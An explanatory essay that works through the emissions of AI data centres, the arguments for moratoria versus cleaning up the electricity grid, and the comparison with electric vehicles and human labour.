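# Does AI's energy use justify opposing it, or should the grid be fixed instead?

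## How AI use turns into carbon emissions

AI runs on electricity, and much of the world's electricity still comes from burning coal, gas and oil. Some people conclude that governments should restrict AI or that individuals should avoid it. Others blame the power supply and argue for cleaner power plants.

Both sides are arguing about the same chain of causes. When someone sends a request to an AI model, chips in a data centre (a building full of servers, with its own cooling and power equipment) use electricity to answer it, and a power plant raises its output, perhaps by burning more fuel. Emissions can be reduced at any of these steps, but Google acknowledges in *Driving sustainable innovation for society* that it is building AI infrastructure faster than the grids that supply it are getting cleaner.

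### Training, inference and electricity

Training is the long computation that produces a model. Inference is the running of the finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, puts the training of a recent frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, at around 10^26 calculations, and a single chatbot response at around 10^14. On those round numbers a model's responses match its training run after about a trillion of them. A service that answers three billion requests a day gets there in eleven months. (The comparison is loose, because a calculation does not cost the same energy in both settings.)

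Whether training or inference uses more computing depends a good deal on what counts as training. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) cites estimates that inference may take more than 90% of the computing over a language model's life. But Ostrovsky reports that developers use many times as much computing on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release as on the final training run. At the three developers in Epoch AI's comparison, the final run came to less than a quarter of research computing. Counting all of this work as training gives training a larger share than counting only the final run. To estimate the full emissions of one request, Kim and colleagues suggest spreading the training emissions over all the requests the model is expected to answer, a number that nobody knows in advance.

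Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours (Wh), so a television that draws 100 watts uses 100 Wh in an hour. Developers describe their data centres in gigawatts, or billions of watts, because the electricity supply must meet peak demand. Emissions depend on energy, because a power plant burns fuel for as long as it runs. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the consumption of all the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, equivalent to a steady 55 gigawatts. The advertised capacity of a new site usually overstates what it will use at first, because operators install servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they initially need.

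### From the chip to the power plant

AI calculations run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar specialised chips, which draw only part of a data centre's electricity. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the 0.24 Wh used by a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. The AI chips used 58%, the ordinary processors and memory in the same machines used 25%, machines kept idle in reserve for surges in traffic used 10%, and the building used about 8%.

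Researchers without access to Google's meters have to estimate most of this with multipliers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) starts with measured GPU power, then multiplies it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 to account for the building. With those factors, GPUs use only 48% of the electricity, so a study that measures only GPUs misses about half the total. Below, "computing energy" means the energy used by all the computing equipment.

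The multiplier for the building is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). It is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 means there is no overhead. At 2.0, every watt of computing needs a second watt for cooling and power distribution. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52 across the sites in its annual survey, or 1.36 when sites are weighted by size. New large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower, and Google reports 1.09 for its own fleet. PUE measures only the building's overhead. Electricity used by idle servers still counts as computing use, so a data centre can have an excellent PUE and still waste a lot of electricity.

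The last link is carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour (kWh). "Equivalent" means that the figure includes other gases, such as methane, converted into the amount of CO2 that would warm the climate as much. With that the chain becomes a multiplication:

**emissions = computing energy × PUE × carbon intensity**

If the servers in a modern data centre with a PUE of 1.3 use 1 kWh, the whole site draws 1.3 kWh. In India, where coal supplies most of the power, the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) puts carbon intensity at 695 grams per kWh in 2025, so generating that electricity emits about 904 grams. At the IEA's world average of 435 grams per kWh, it emits about 566 grams. In France, where almost all power comes from low-carbon sources, chiefly nuclear and hydropower, the grid operator RTE reports 19.6 grams per kWh, so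 it emits about 25 grams.

| Electricity supply (2025) | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | 1 kWh of computing, PUE 1.09 | PUE 1.3 | PUE 1.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 695 | 758 g | 904 g | 1,056 g |
| World average | 435 | 474 g | 566 g | 661 g |
| France | 19.6 | 21 g | 25 g | 30 g |

Moving a computation from an average data center to one of Google's cuts its emissions by a little over a quarter, while moving it from the Indian grid to the French one cuts them by a factor of 35. Efficient data centers help, but the electricity supply makes a much larger difference. People who blame the grid start from this fact, but it isn't enough to settle the question, because someone still has to add the clean supply, and computing energy, the first term in the formula, can grow without limit.

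The carbon intensities are estimates, and sources differ. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, gives 458 grams for the world and 670 for India. It gives 210 for the European Union, while the IEA gives 170. The French figure covers only emissions from power stations. RTE gives 29.0 grams when it includes fuel extraction and plant construction.

Carbon intensity also changes by the hour. In France it stayed below 15 grams for almost half of 2025 and peaked at 58. A careful calculation therefore multiplies the energy used in each short interval by the carbon intensity at that time, then adds up the results. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) uses this method.

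Emissions estimates also depend on whether they count a company's clean-electricity contracts. A location-based carbon intensity describes the grid around the data centre, while a market-based one credits the company for clean electricity it has bought. For 2024, Google's location-based figure was 345 grams per kWh and its market-based figure was 94. Elsworth and colleagues use the market-based figure and get 0.023 grams for the electricity behind the median prompt. The location-based figure gives 0.083 grams, with the same chips, building and local power plants. The lower number fairly describes the prompt's effect only to the extent that Google's purchases cause clean generation that would not otherwise have happened.

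### Average and marginal emissions

All these carbon intensities are averages. *ElectricityEmissions.jl* (2024), a paper on software for comparing such measures, defines average emissions as the total emissions of a power system divided by its total load. Average emissions can differ widely from marginal emissions, which are those of the generators that would respond if the load changed by a small amount.

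A small grid might supply 100 kWh, 90 from hydropower and 10 from a gas plant. RTE puts life-cycle emissions at 6 grams per kWh for hydropower and 389 for an efficient gas plant. At those rates, the grid emits 90 × 6 + 10 × 389 = 4,430 grams, an average of 44 grams per kWh, which is very low. If a data centre then needs 1 kWh more, emissions rise by 389 grams, because the dam's operator was already going to use all the water in the reservoir and the gas plant has to supply the extra unit.

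Average accounting assigns the data centre much less than that. The grid now emits 4,819 grams for 101 kWh, or 48 grams per kWh, so the data centre's share for its 1 kWh is 48 grams. The other 341 grams are spread across the other customers, whose average rises slightly even though their own use hasn't changed.

Real grids sometimes behave this way. When drought cut Brazil's hydropower in 2025, wind and solar covered much of the gap, but gas generation also rose by 12%, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026*. In the European Union, gas generation rose by 8%, mainly for the same reason. Other plants have to generate more when hydropower falls, just as they do when demand rises.

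The gap extends beyond hydropower. In *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals*, Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues (2024) compared average and marginal carbon intensity in 65 regions and found very little correlation between them. Scheduling computing to minimise one can increase the other.

In an argument about AI, the average figure is useful for dividing up responsibility for past emissions, because the shares add up to the total. The marginal figure is the right one for estimating how an additional data centre changes emissions, and WattTime's *Average vs. Marginal Emissions* claims a scientific consensus for using it when deciding where to put new loads. But nobody can observe the marginal figure, because it depends on what each plant would have generated otherwise, and meters show only what it did generate. Electricity Maps' *From power markets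 to reality* explains that the company, which sells carbon data, worked with marginal emissions for almost a decade and then stopped offering them in 2024. WattTime supplies marginal data, so each organisation is defending its own product, but a counterfactual is still difficult to check.

The 389 grams in the example is a short-run figure, which takes the existing plants as given. But a data centre runs for many years, and its demand can change what gets built. If utilities respond with wind farms, the long-run figure falls towards the 16 grams per kWh that RTE gives for onshore wind. If they respond with another gas plant, it stays near 389 for as long as that plant operates. Gagnon and colleagues, in a paper listed in Electricity Maps' *About marginal emissions*, argue that short-run rates leave out important effects of this kind. A good part of the disagreement about AI and the grid is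 about the long-run figure, which depends on what utilities and technology companies build.

### Emissions from making the hardware

The formula covers operational emissions, which come from running the equipment. Making the chips, servers and buildings causes embodied emissions. Analysts spread these over the hardware's working life and assign each computation a share based on how many hours it uses the hardware. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, report that manufacturing and transporting one Google AI chip emits 208 to 585 kilograms of CO2-equivalent, depending on the chip's generation. They found no comparable study by a GPU maker.

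With so little data, estimates of the embodied share of emissions vary widely. Schön and colleagues quote 11% for Mistral Large 2, a French company's language model, and 22% for the development of BLOOM, an older open model. *OpenDC-STEAM* (2026), a data-centre simulation study, assumes 40%. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* attributes 13 grams per GPU-hour to manufacturing, but describes its manufacturing estimates as rough. For a GPU drawing 700 watts, at the carbon intensity of the grid in that study, 13 grams is less than 3% of the total.

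Some of the spread arises because cleaner electricity reduces operational emissions but not embodied ones. Elsworth and colleagues attribute about 0.010 grams of emissions per Gemini prompt to the hardware, which is 30% of the total under Google's market-based carbon intensity and 11% under the location-based one. If a company cleans up its electricity while buying more and more chips, a growing share of its emissions will come from its suppliers. Something like this seems to be happening at Google, whose operational emissions fell by 2% in its 2026 report while supply-chain emissions rose by 25%, according to the trade site PPC Land.

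### Why AI's share has to be estimated

The first term of the formula is unknown for AI as a whole. A data centre's electricity meter records one total for email, video, storage and AI, and Kim and colleagues complain that companies do not systematically disclose their energy data. The IEA notes that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI, and it asks technology companies to disclose data more systematically.

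Outsiders can instead estimate AI's electricity use from the hardware, by multiplying the number of AI servers by the power each one draws and the hours it is assumed to be busy. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, estimates that "AI-optimized" servers will account for 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026. This estimate leaves out AI work on ordinary servers and includes any other work the AI servers do. Total data-centre electricity use is also uncertain. Gartner's figure for 2025 is 447 TWh, about 8% below the IEA's.

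## The two positions and what each must show

People who oppose AI on climate grounds have mostly campaigned against data centres. In February 2025 more than 100 organisations signed Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, a statement for an international AI summit in Paris that asked governments for "moratoria or caps" on data centres' energy use. A moratorium here means a temporary ban on approving or building new data centres. *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), by the US environmental group Food & Water Watch, says the group first called for a nationwide moratorium in October 2025 and was probably the first national organisation to do so. On 8 December the group sent Congress a joint letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), with more than 230 signatories, including Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth US. They want the ban to last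 until adequate regulations are in force.

The campaign grew quickly, partly because the climate movement had lost its earlier projects. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, reports that the Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labour and social justice groups, closed at the end of 2025, and that its campaigns director went on to fight data centres. A second letter to Congress in June 2026 had more than 500 signatories, though Yoder notes that the Sierra Club, one of the best-known US environmental groups, did not sign. In July, the climate group 350.org called for a moratorium on new data centres in *350.org US calls for moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Greenpeace Australia Pacific made the same demand in *‘Energy Vampires’* (2026), as did Global Action Plan in Britain in *Tell the Government to stop dirty data centres*.

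On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centers (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). New York has since become the first state to impose its own moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York’s data center moratorium is not the answer*.

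### The argument for opposing AI

The campaigners' letters list harms, and climate is only one of them, alongside water, electricity bills and jobs. Put in order, the climate argument has four premises:

1. Emissions have to fall fast, and AI adds a large amount to them.
2. The added emissions are avoidable, because nobody has to build the data centres.
3. The benefits of AI do not warrant the added emissions.
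4. Restricting AI would reduce them.

If all four hold, governments should restrict AI.

The signatories of the December letter wrote that fossil fuels supply 56% of data centres' electricity. That figure is an average, so we can't use it to work out what the next data centre will emit. The Center for Biological Diversity, cited in the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, forecasts that US data-centre emissions will triple by 2035, when they would take up 44% of what the power sector could emit under the country's climate target. The forecast assumes that gas and coal will supply most of the power, which people who want to fix the grid hope to change.

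The energy writer Chris Nelder is angry about what has happened to existing climate plans. In planning proceedings, utilities fought to keep their fossil plants running while consumer advocates and utility commission staff worked out how to replace them with renewables. Nelder (2026) writes in *NN#3* that data centres now get approval by bypassing those proceedings. He thinks gas or even diesel generators power nearly all the new sites, and he asks whether people have to accept the sites at all. The newsletter Slow Boring responds to complaints of this kind with the example of a state that planned in 2019 to reach 100% clean electricity in 30 years and then builds every clean plant in the plan. If demand grows more than expected, the state still misses its target, and its institutions start wishing the data centres would go away. This is a fair criticism of percentage targets. But Nelder's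 complaint still holds if gas plants supply the extra demand, because the state then also emits more tonnes.

The fullest defence of the claim that the emissions are avoidable is Winston Yau's *Data Center Energy Demand Should be Contested*, written for the Climate and Community Institute, a think tank. Yau argues that the public should decide which demand to serve, whereas most proposals take the demand from data centres as given and look for the least harmful way to meet it. Equipment is late, grid connection queues are slow, and the Trump administration is hostile to renewables, so connecting a data centre leaves less capacity for other uses. Yau would rather use that capacity for electric heating and transport, green steel and battery factories. His argument therefore applies even to a data centre with clean power.

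Bill McKibben, the climate writer who co-founded 350.org, came to support the moratorium gradually. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, written around October 2025, he thought it was too early to know how much power AI would need. He recalled that the US coal industry had claimed in 1999 that information technology would use half the country's electricity by 2020. By about February 2026, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, he called the demand for a moratorium "sound", arguing that society should pause before AI remakes it and before adding far more carbon to the atmosphere.

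McKibben doubted AI's benefits partly because he thought language models might be close to the limit of their abilities. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens that reason. Yau thinks employers use AI to slow hiring, intensify work and weaken their workers' bargaining position, all of which gets worse if AI works well. Someone who agrees with him can accept every claim about what AI can do and still deny that the emissions are worth it.

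The remaining question is what a restriction would achieve. A local ban may only move a project, and Yau himself points out that technology companies can afford to take a data centre to another utility or region if they dislike the terms. That is a reason to want a national ban, but companies can also build abroad. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* addresses this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries would qualify at first, so the export ban would apply to most of the world, at least for hardware under US control. Without a rule like this, emissions avoided in the United States could instead occur in a country whose grid burns more coal.

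### The argument for fixing the grid

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Electricity can be made clean.
2. The harm comes from how power plants generate the electricity, and not from what people use it for.
3. Demand from data centres can pay for new clean supply.
4. Restricting AI loses its benefits and leaves the dirty grid in place.

If these hold, governments should clean up the power supply and let AI grow.

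An early statement of this position is *Unmasking the Fear of AI's Energy Demand*, written around 2024 by Ramachandran, Lloyd and Wang for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours technological answers to environmental problems. They expect utilities and technology companies to meet the new demand with a mix of sources that includes nuclear, geothermal and hydropower. They also compare data centres with electric cars, whose electricity use attracts far less concern. Some of their evidence is out of date, such as survey data showing that 1% of US businesses used large language models, but their argument about supply does not depend on it.

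Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). He accepted that AI's total energy use is a fair concern, but not the energy used by a single query. According to Business Today's *It takes a lot of energy to train a human too* (2026), he also said that "we need to move towards nuclear or wind and solar very quickly". In a May 2025 Senate hearing that McKibben quotes, Altman had expected the short-term answer to be "more natural gas". The two statements are compatible, but together they amount to a plan to build gas plants first, and a gas plant built as a stopgap can run for decades.

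Hardly anyone in this debate denies that electricity can be made clean, but they disagree about how. Ramachandran and colleagues argue that data centres need continuous power, which wind and solar cannot provide alone without a lot of spare capacity and cheap storage. Lovins and Locke, in *AI*, call renewables "by far the cheaper, faster choice" for data centres. The Green Screen Coalition also wants renewables, and regards nuclear power as largely a distraction because small reactors will take so long to arrive. Politics can also stop a country from building a clean grid, even when it has the technology. In October 2025 McKibben reported the cancellation of Esmeralda 7, a group of solar projects in Nevada with a planned capacity of 6.2 gigawatts, and blamed the Trump administration's hostility to clean energy.

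AI's emissions depend on both its energy use and the carbon intensity of its power. Cutting either to zero would eliminate the emissions, so the arithmetic doesn't show that the grid is to blame. A better argument for fixing the grid is that clean power removes the emissions and keeps the service, while a ban removes both. That argument is persuasive when clean power is available in time, but for a data centre that opens next year next to a gas plant, clean power may not be an option yet.

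Much therefore depends on whether demand from data centres finances new supply. An article in Columbia University's State of the Planet argues that data centres can anchor investment in clean energy and storage because their demand is high, steady and predictable. A developer can borrow against a contract with such a buyer to build new capacity. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) objects that powering every data centre with renewables would take an enormous construction effort and replace none of the fossil power already in use.

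A made-up grid shows what the two positions disagree about. Suppose new clean plants will supply 100 TWh a year, and each unit they supply displaces a unit from an efficient gas plant, at the 389 grams per kWh used earlier. If new data centres use 40 TWh a year, the clean plants displace only 60 TWh of gas power, and emissions are 15.6 million tonnes a year higher than without the data centres. That holds even if the data centres' owners have contracts for 40 TWh of the clean power, because the plants would have been built anyway. If the owners' money leads to additional clean plants that supply 40 TWh a year, the increase disappears. If those additional plants supply 50 TWh, emissions are lower than they would have been without the data centres.

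A purchase has additionality if it causes new construction in this way. Data centres can cure a shortage of buyers. When the shortage is of permits, equipment or grid connections, a data centre is more likely to take clean power from someone else, unless its owner also helps to remove the bottleneck. Greenpeace Australia Pacific found that none of the operators in its report adequately proved that their contracts had added renewable power, though this does not show that the contracts added none. Yau adds the political risk that clean energy may become unpopular through its association with data centres. In Alabama, he writes, a proposal to pair a Meta data centre with renewable power has given opponents an opportunity to seek a ban on large solar farms.

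An opinion piece published by C3, a news outlet for conservatives who care about climate, argues that a national freeze would replace targeted solutions with a sweeping ban and hold back innovation. A comment on the writer Andy Masley's blog, apparently by Masley, says climate policy should look for the largest reductions wherever they are and should not single out an industry for being new. A ban on new data centres does not close any existing power plant, but growing demand can keep old plants open. The AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Expansion of the Fossil Fuel Industry for AI Data Centers* describes states keeping coal plants running for data centres. Where that is the reason the plants stay open, a restriction could make the existing grid cleaner too.

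Masley is better known for a different argument, that data centres are not especially resource-intensive, which he makes in Bateman and Masley (2026), *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode. If he is right, the first premise of the case for restriction is false, and the case can be rejected without showing that the grid can be fixed.

### Building only under conditions

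Some people take a middle position and would let companies build data centres under certain conditions. The clearest example is the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large US environmental group. NRDC's *At the Crossroads* says that growth in electricity demand is not inherently bad. Nearly every plan for cutting emissions includes some, because cars and heating have to switch to electricity. But NRDC expects data centres to lock in carbon emissions for decades if there are no guardrails. The speed of the growth is a large part of the problem. Jackson Morris, quoted in NRDC's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid*, says it is happening "15 years sooner and 10 times faster than we thought".

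In *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet* (November 2026), NRDC's Manish Bapna widened the argument by attributing the backlash both to how companies build data centres and to distrust of the AI that the centres power. Bapna wants to tackle the two together. Strict power rules would address only the first, because people who fear what AI will do to their jobs would still fear it if data centres ran on wind.

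The conditions vary in strictness. Greenpeace's *Climate Divide Data Centers* demands that operators use only renewable electricity that is verifiably additional, with no new fossil capacity. The Green Screen Coalition also wants the renewable power to be local, and would put schools, hospitals, households and the electrification of heat and transport ahead of AI when energy is scarce. If society does decide to build AI, McKibben's condition is "Bring Your Own New Clean Energy".

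Many supporters of a moratorium want similar rules and propose only a temporary ban. They disagree with NRDC about what should happen until the rules exist. A moratorium stops construction in the meantime, so a slow legislature means fewer data centres. Without a moratorium, developers can keep building while politicians negotiate, and more gas plants get built the longer that takes. Strict conditions can also work as a ban. The Green Screen Coalition's terms would stop construction if no developer could find additional local renewable power.

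### What exactly to oppose

"Opposing AI" can mean at least four things, and the energy argument supports some of them better than others. A useful test is whether the objection would remain if AI ran entirely on clean power.

The narrowest form of opposition targets data centres with their own gas plants. Project Drawdown's *Data centers can’t come at the cost of community health* singles out privately powered sites as a threat to climate and communities, and the AI Now Institute separately demands a ban on fossil expansion for AI. Clean power would fully meet the climate objection. Many people who want to fix the grid could support such a ban, since it regulates how power is supplied.

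A campaign against new data centres in general would also affect sites for email, video and cryptocurrency, and the December letter names cryptocurrency as a cause of the boom. Clean power would not resolve the signatories' complaints about water and jobs. They could also oppose a solar-powered data centre because, as Yau argues, the panels and grid connections have better uses. A moratorium can reduce the supply of clean power if local politicians extend the idea to power plants. In an interview with Heatmap, a representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group that supports moratoria, warned policymakers not to halt wind and solar by accident.

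Sanders's bill targets frontier AI itself. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, plus other sites above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled servers. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws for federal review of AI products before release and for sharing AI's economic gains with workers. The bill would also require that new sites not worsen climate change. One of its opening findings concerns electricity use, and nearly all the others concern jobs, surveillance or the dangers of advanced AI. A perfectly clean grid would not end this moratorium, so the climate argument can add to the case for such a bill but cannot justify it on its own.

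Masley holds the reverse combination of views. He rejects the environmental case against data centres but is very worried about risks from advanced AI. He doubts that the backlash against data centres alone will make AI much safer.

Personal use is also a separate question. A person can stop using chatbots without supporting any law, or use them daily and still vote for a moratorium. Altman's distinction between a query and the total applies here. Since each request uses a tiny amount of energy, people have little reason to worry about their own requests, but we can't infer much from that about an industry that answers billions of them a day.

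### The questions that evidence can answer

How much benefit would justify a tonne of CO2, and who should get to decide, are partly questions of value. The rest of the disagreement turns on facts:

- How much energy do AI tasks and training runs use, and how much do they add up to? If the total is small and stays small, the case for restriction is weak however dirty the grid is.
- Which power plants run, stay open or get built because of data centres? This determines the added emissions.
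- Do data centres bring clean plants that would not otherwise exist, and soon enough? If they mostly outbid other customers for clean power, contracts and pledges do not rescue the case for letting AI grow.
- Do restrictions prevent emissions, or move them to another state or country?
- Does AI raise or lower emissions in the rest of the economy? Using it to extract more oil could make the total worse even on a clean grid, while using it to run energy systems more efficiently could offset some of what the data centres emit.

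## The comparison with electric vehicles

Most people who want lower emissions support electric cars, even though most of the grids that charge them still burn gas or coal. They also want cleaner power plants. People who would rather fix the grid than restrict AI argue that the same reasoning should apply to data centres.

MIT Technology Review's climate newsletter *AI is an energy hog* (May 2024) called rising demand from AI "in some ways no different" from that of electric vehicles, heat pumps or growing factories, and said what matters is how the power sector meets it. Ramachandran and colleagues quoted forecasts of 391 TWh for US electric transport in 2030 and 320 to 390 TWh for US data centres. But they also quoted a forecast of only 131 TWh for electric vehicles, so the two loads match only if the higher forecast is right. ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank, makes a related argument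 in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026). It wants policymakers to help every kind of project connect to the grid, including housing and hospitals, "rather than restricting one category of demand".

Part of the analogy holds. Electric cars and servers both cause their operating emissions at the power plants that supply them. When a grid gets cleaner, the cars and servers already connected to it do too, whereas a petrol car burns petrol until it is scrapped. Both are also new loads that need new supply. In the small hydropower grid described earlier, an extra kilowatt-hour makes the gas plant run harder whether it goes to a car or to a data centre. Someone whose only objection to AI is that its electricity is dirty should therefore object to electric cars too.

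### What an electric car replaces

The main difference is that a driver who switches to an electric car stops burning petrol. The formula for emissions needs another term:

**net emissions = electricity used × carbon intensity − emissions displaced**

The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the world's electric vehicles used about 250 TWh in 2025 and displaced 1.7 million barrels of oil a day, which works out at roughly 0.4 litres of oil for each kilowatt-hour of charging. After subtracting the emissions from generating the electricity, the IEA estimates that the vehicles avoided 190 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. That is a net saving of 760 grams per kWh.

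These numbers also give the grid carbon intensity at which an electric vehicle stops reducing emissions. The 760 grams is what remains after subtracting charging emissions, so the break-even point is 760 grams plus whatever the charging emitted. If the fleet charged at the world average of 435 grams, the break-even point is 1,195 grams per kWh. Even if all the charging had been carbon-free, which it wasn't, the break-even point would be 760 grams, still above the 695 grams of India's coal-heavy grid.

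Suppose an electric car uses 20 kWh per 100 kilometres, a round number chosen for illustration. At the fleet's average rates, driving it 100 kilometres displaces 23.9 kg of emissions. The table compares that trip with 20 kWh used in a data centre that replaces nothing.

| Electricity supply | Emissions from generating 20 kWh | Net effect in the car | Net effect in the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
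| France | 0.4 kg | −23.5 kg | +0.4 kg |
| World average | 8.7 kg | −15.2 kg | +8.7 kg |
| India | 13.9 kg | −10.0 kg | +13.9 kg |

The fleet includes buses and lorries, so a particular car may do better or worse than this. The estimate also leaves out the emissions from making the battery. But the result doesn't depend on a clean grid. China gets more than half its electricity from coal, and more than half of the 2025 savings came from vehicles there. The savings also grow as electric vehicles use more electricity. Under current policies, the IEA expects them to use more than 1,500 TWh and avoid over 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035.

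At the world average carbon intensity, the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 comes to about 211 million tonnes of emissions, slightly more than electric vehicles saved. That figure covers email and video as well as AI, and it doesn't subtract any emissions that data centres helped avoid. A data centre, like an electric car, avoids emissions only when it replaces something dirtier. An electric car bought by someone who used to cycle avoids none. Most electric cars do replace petrol driving, but a chatbot's answer may replace a web search, an hour of someone's work or nothing at all.

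MIT Technology Review's list includes both electricity uses that replace burning fuel and uses that only add demand. A heat pump usually replaces a boiler, so it avoids the boiler's emissions, much as an electric car avoids those of a petrol car. A new factory may just make more goods without replacing anything, and AI looks more like the factory.

### Whether AI replaces human work

One way to credit AI with savings is to count the emissions of the people whose work it does. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page of text than a human writer. For ChatGPT, they started with an informal online estimate of 0.38 grams per query. They then added 1.84 grams for training, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model from scratch every month and that ChatGPT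 answered ten million queries a day, which brought the total to about 2.2 grams.

For the human, they took the annual footprint of a US resident, 15 tonnes, which is 1.7 kg an hour. Writing 250 words takes about 0.8 hours at 300 words an hour, a pace they credit to Mark Twain, so a page costs 1,400 grams. (Dividing 1,400 by 2.2 gives about 640, although the paper reports a ratio of 1,100 for this pair.)

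The 15 tonnes cover the person's whole life, including holidays, home heating and public services. Sasha Luccioni, then climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans* that nobody can attribute a lifetime's carbon footprint to a profession. The industrial ecologist Stefan Pauliuk made the same criticism in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art* (LCA means life-cycle assessment). He would count only the office space the writer uses. He added that people generate many AI drafts for each page they keep, so one AI page does not replace one human page. He still expects AI to emit much less per page.

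In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren et al., 2024), Tomlinson and three co-authors responded to the wider dispute. They argue that an employer who hires a writer is "effectively renting a portion of that person's life" and should answer for all the emissions in those hours, just as a salary pays for more than the calories burned in typing. They also used more cautious numbers. When only emissions from electricity are counted, a US writer emits 800 grams over a 500-word page, against 15 grams for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, a ratio of 53. For an Indian writer, the ratio falls to 13.

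Their argument is a reasonable way to divide up responsibility, but it doesn't measure displacement. The problem is the difference between average and marginal emissions. When a company has a chatbot write the page, the writer still heats a home, eats dinner and goes on holiday, so nearly all of the 1,400 grams is still emitted. Switching to an electric car, by contrast, does stop the petrol engine's emissions. Ren and colleagues themselves call a straightforward replacement of people "improbable".

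Sam Altman's version has the same flaw. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying in New Delhi, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." A longer quotation in Gizmodo shows that he was counting 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, but people grow up and eat whether or not anyone trains a model.

A narrower comparison counts only the emissions that work itself causes. *MADP* (2026), a paper on processing invoices with AI, estimates these at 3.5 kg per office worker per day, including commuting, heating, ventilation, air conditioning and equipment. On its assumptions, an AI query emits 0.225 grams, so a worker's day in the office emits as much as about 15,600 queries. If a company actually eliminated a worker's office space and commute, it could run many AI queries and still reduce overall emissions.

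An office usually stays open even when its workers finish tasks faster. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, point out that heating, ventilation and lighting run at roughly fixed rates while a building is occupied. Faster work therefore reduces the building's energy use only if the company gives up floor space or shortens its hours. There is also little sign yet that employers are emptying offices. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reports an effect on employment growth of −0.007 across 686 US occupations from May 2022 to May 2025, with an interval from −0.022 to 0.008. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no displacement or with a modest amount.

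AI could also replace travel. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, reports that an average large-budget film emits about 2,840 tonnes, from sets, generators and the travel of cast, crew and equipment. Generating a scene instead of shooting it on location might therefore avoid substantial emissions. But studios often add generated clips to footage they have already shot, which adds the AI's emissions to those of the shoot.

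The AI side of these comparisons is also out of date. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities, where one visible prompt can set off several calls to a model. They found that multiplying a typical energy figure by the number of visible prompts understates the total by a factor of about 3.4 at present usage, and about 15 in their high-use scenario for 2030. Correcting for a factor of 15 would still leave a ratio of 53 above 1, but could bring a ratio of 13 below 1.

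AI may still deserve credit for reducing emissions elsewhere, for instance by helping engineers run power grids. But anyone claiming that credit has to show which source of emissions stopped running because of AI.

### Growth, location and timing

Electric vehicles and data centres each added about 70 TWh of electricity demand in 2025. These figures come from applying the IEA's growth rates, which Razzouk (2026) reports in *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*, to earlier demand. That was 180 TWh for electric vehicles, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2025* (2025), and 415 TWh for data centres, a figure He and colleagues cite.

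| | Electric vehicles | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in 2024 | 180 TWh | 415 TWh |
| Electricity used in 2025 | 250 TWh | 485 TWh |
| Growth in 2025 | 38% | 17% |
| Share of world demand in 2025 | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The shares are based on world electricity consumption of 28,600 TWh, from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). World demand grew by 3%, or roughly 830 TWh, so each load accounted for about a twelfth of the increase. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more.

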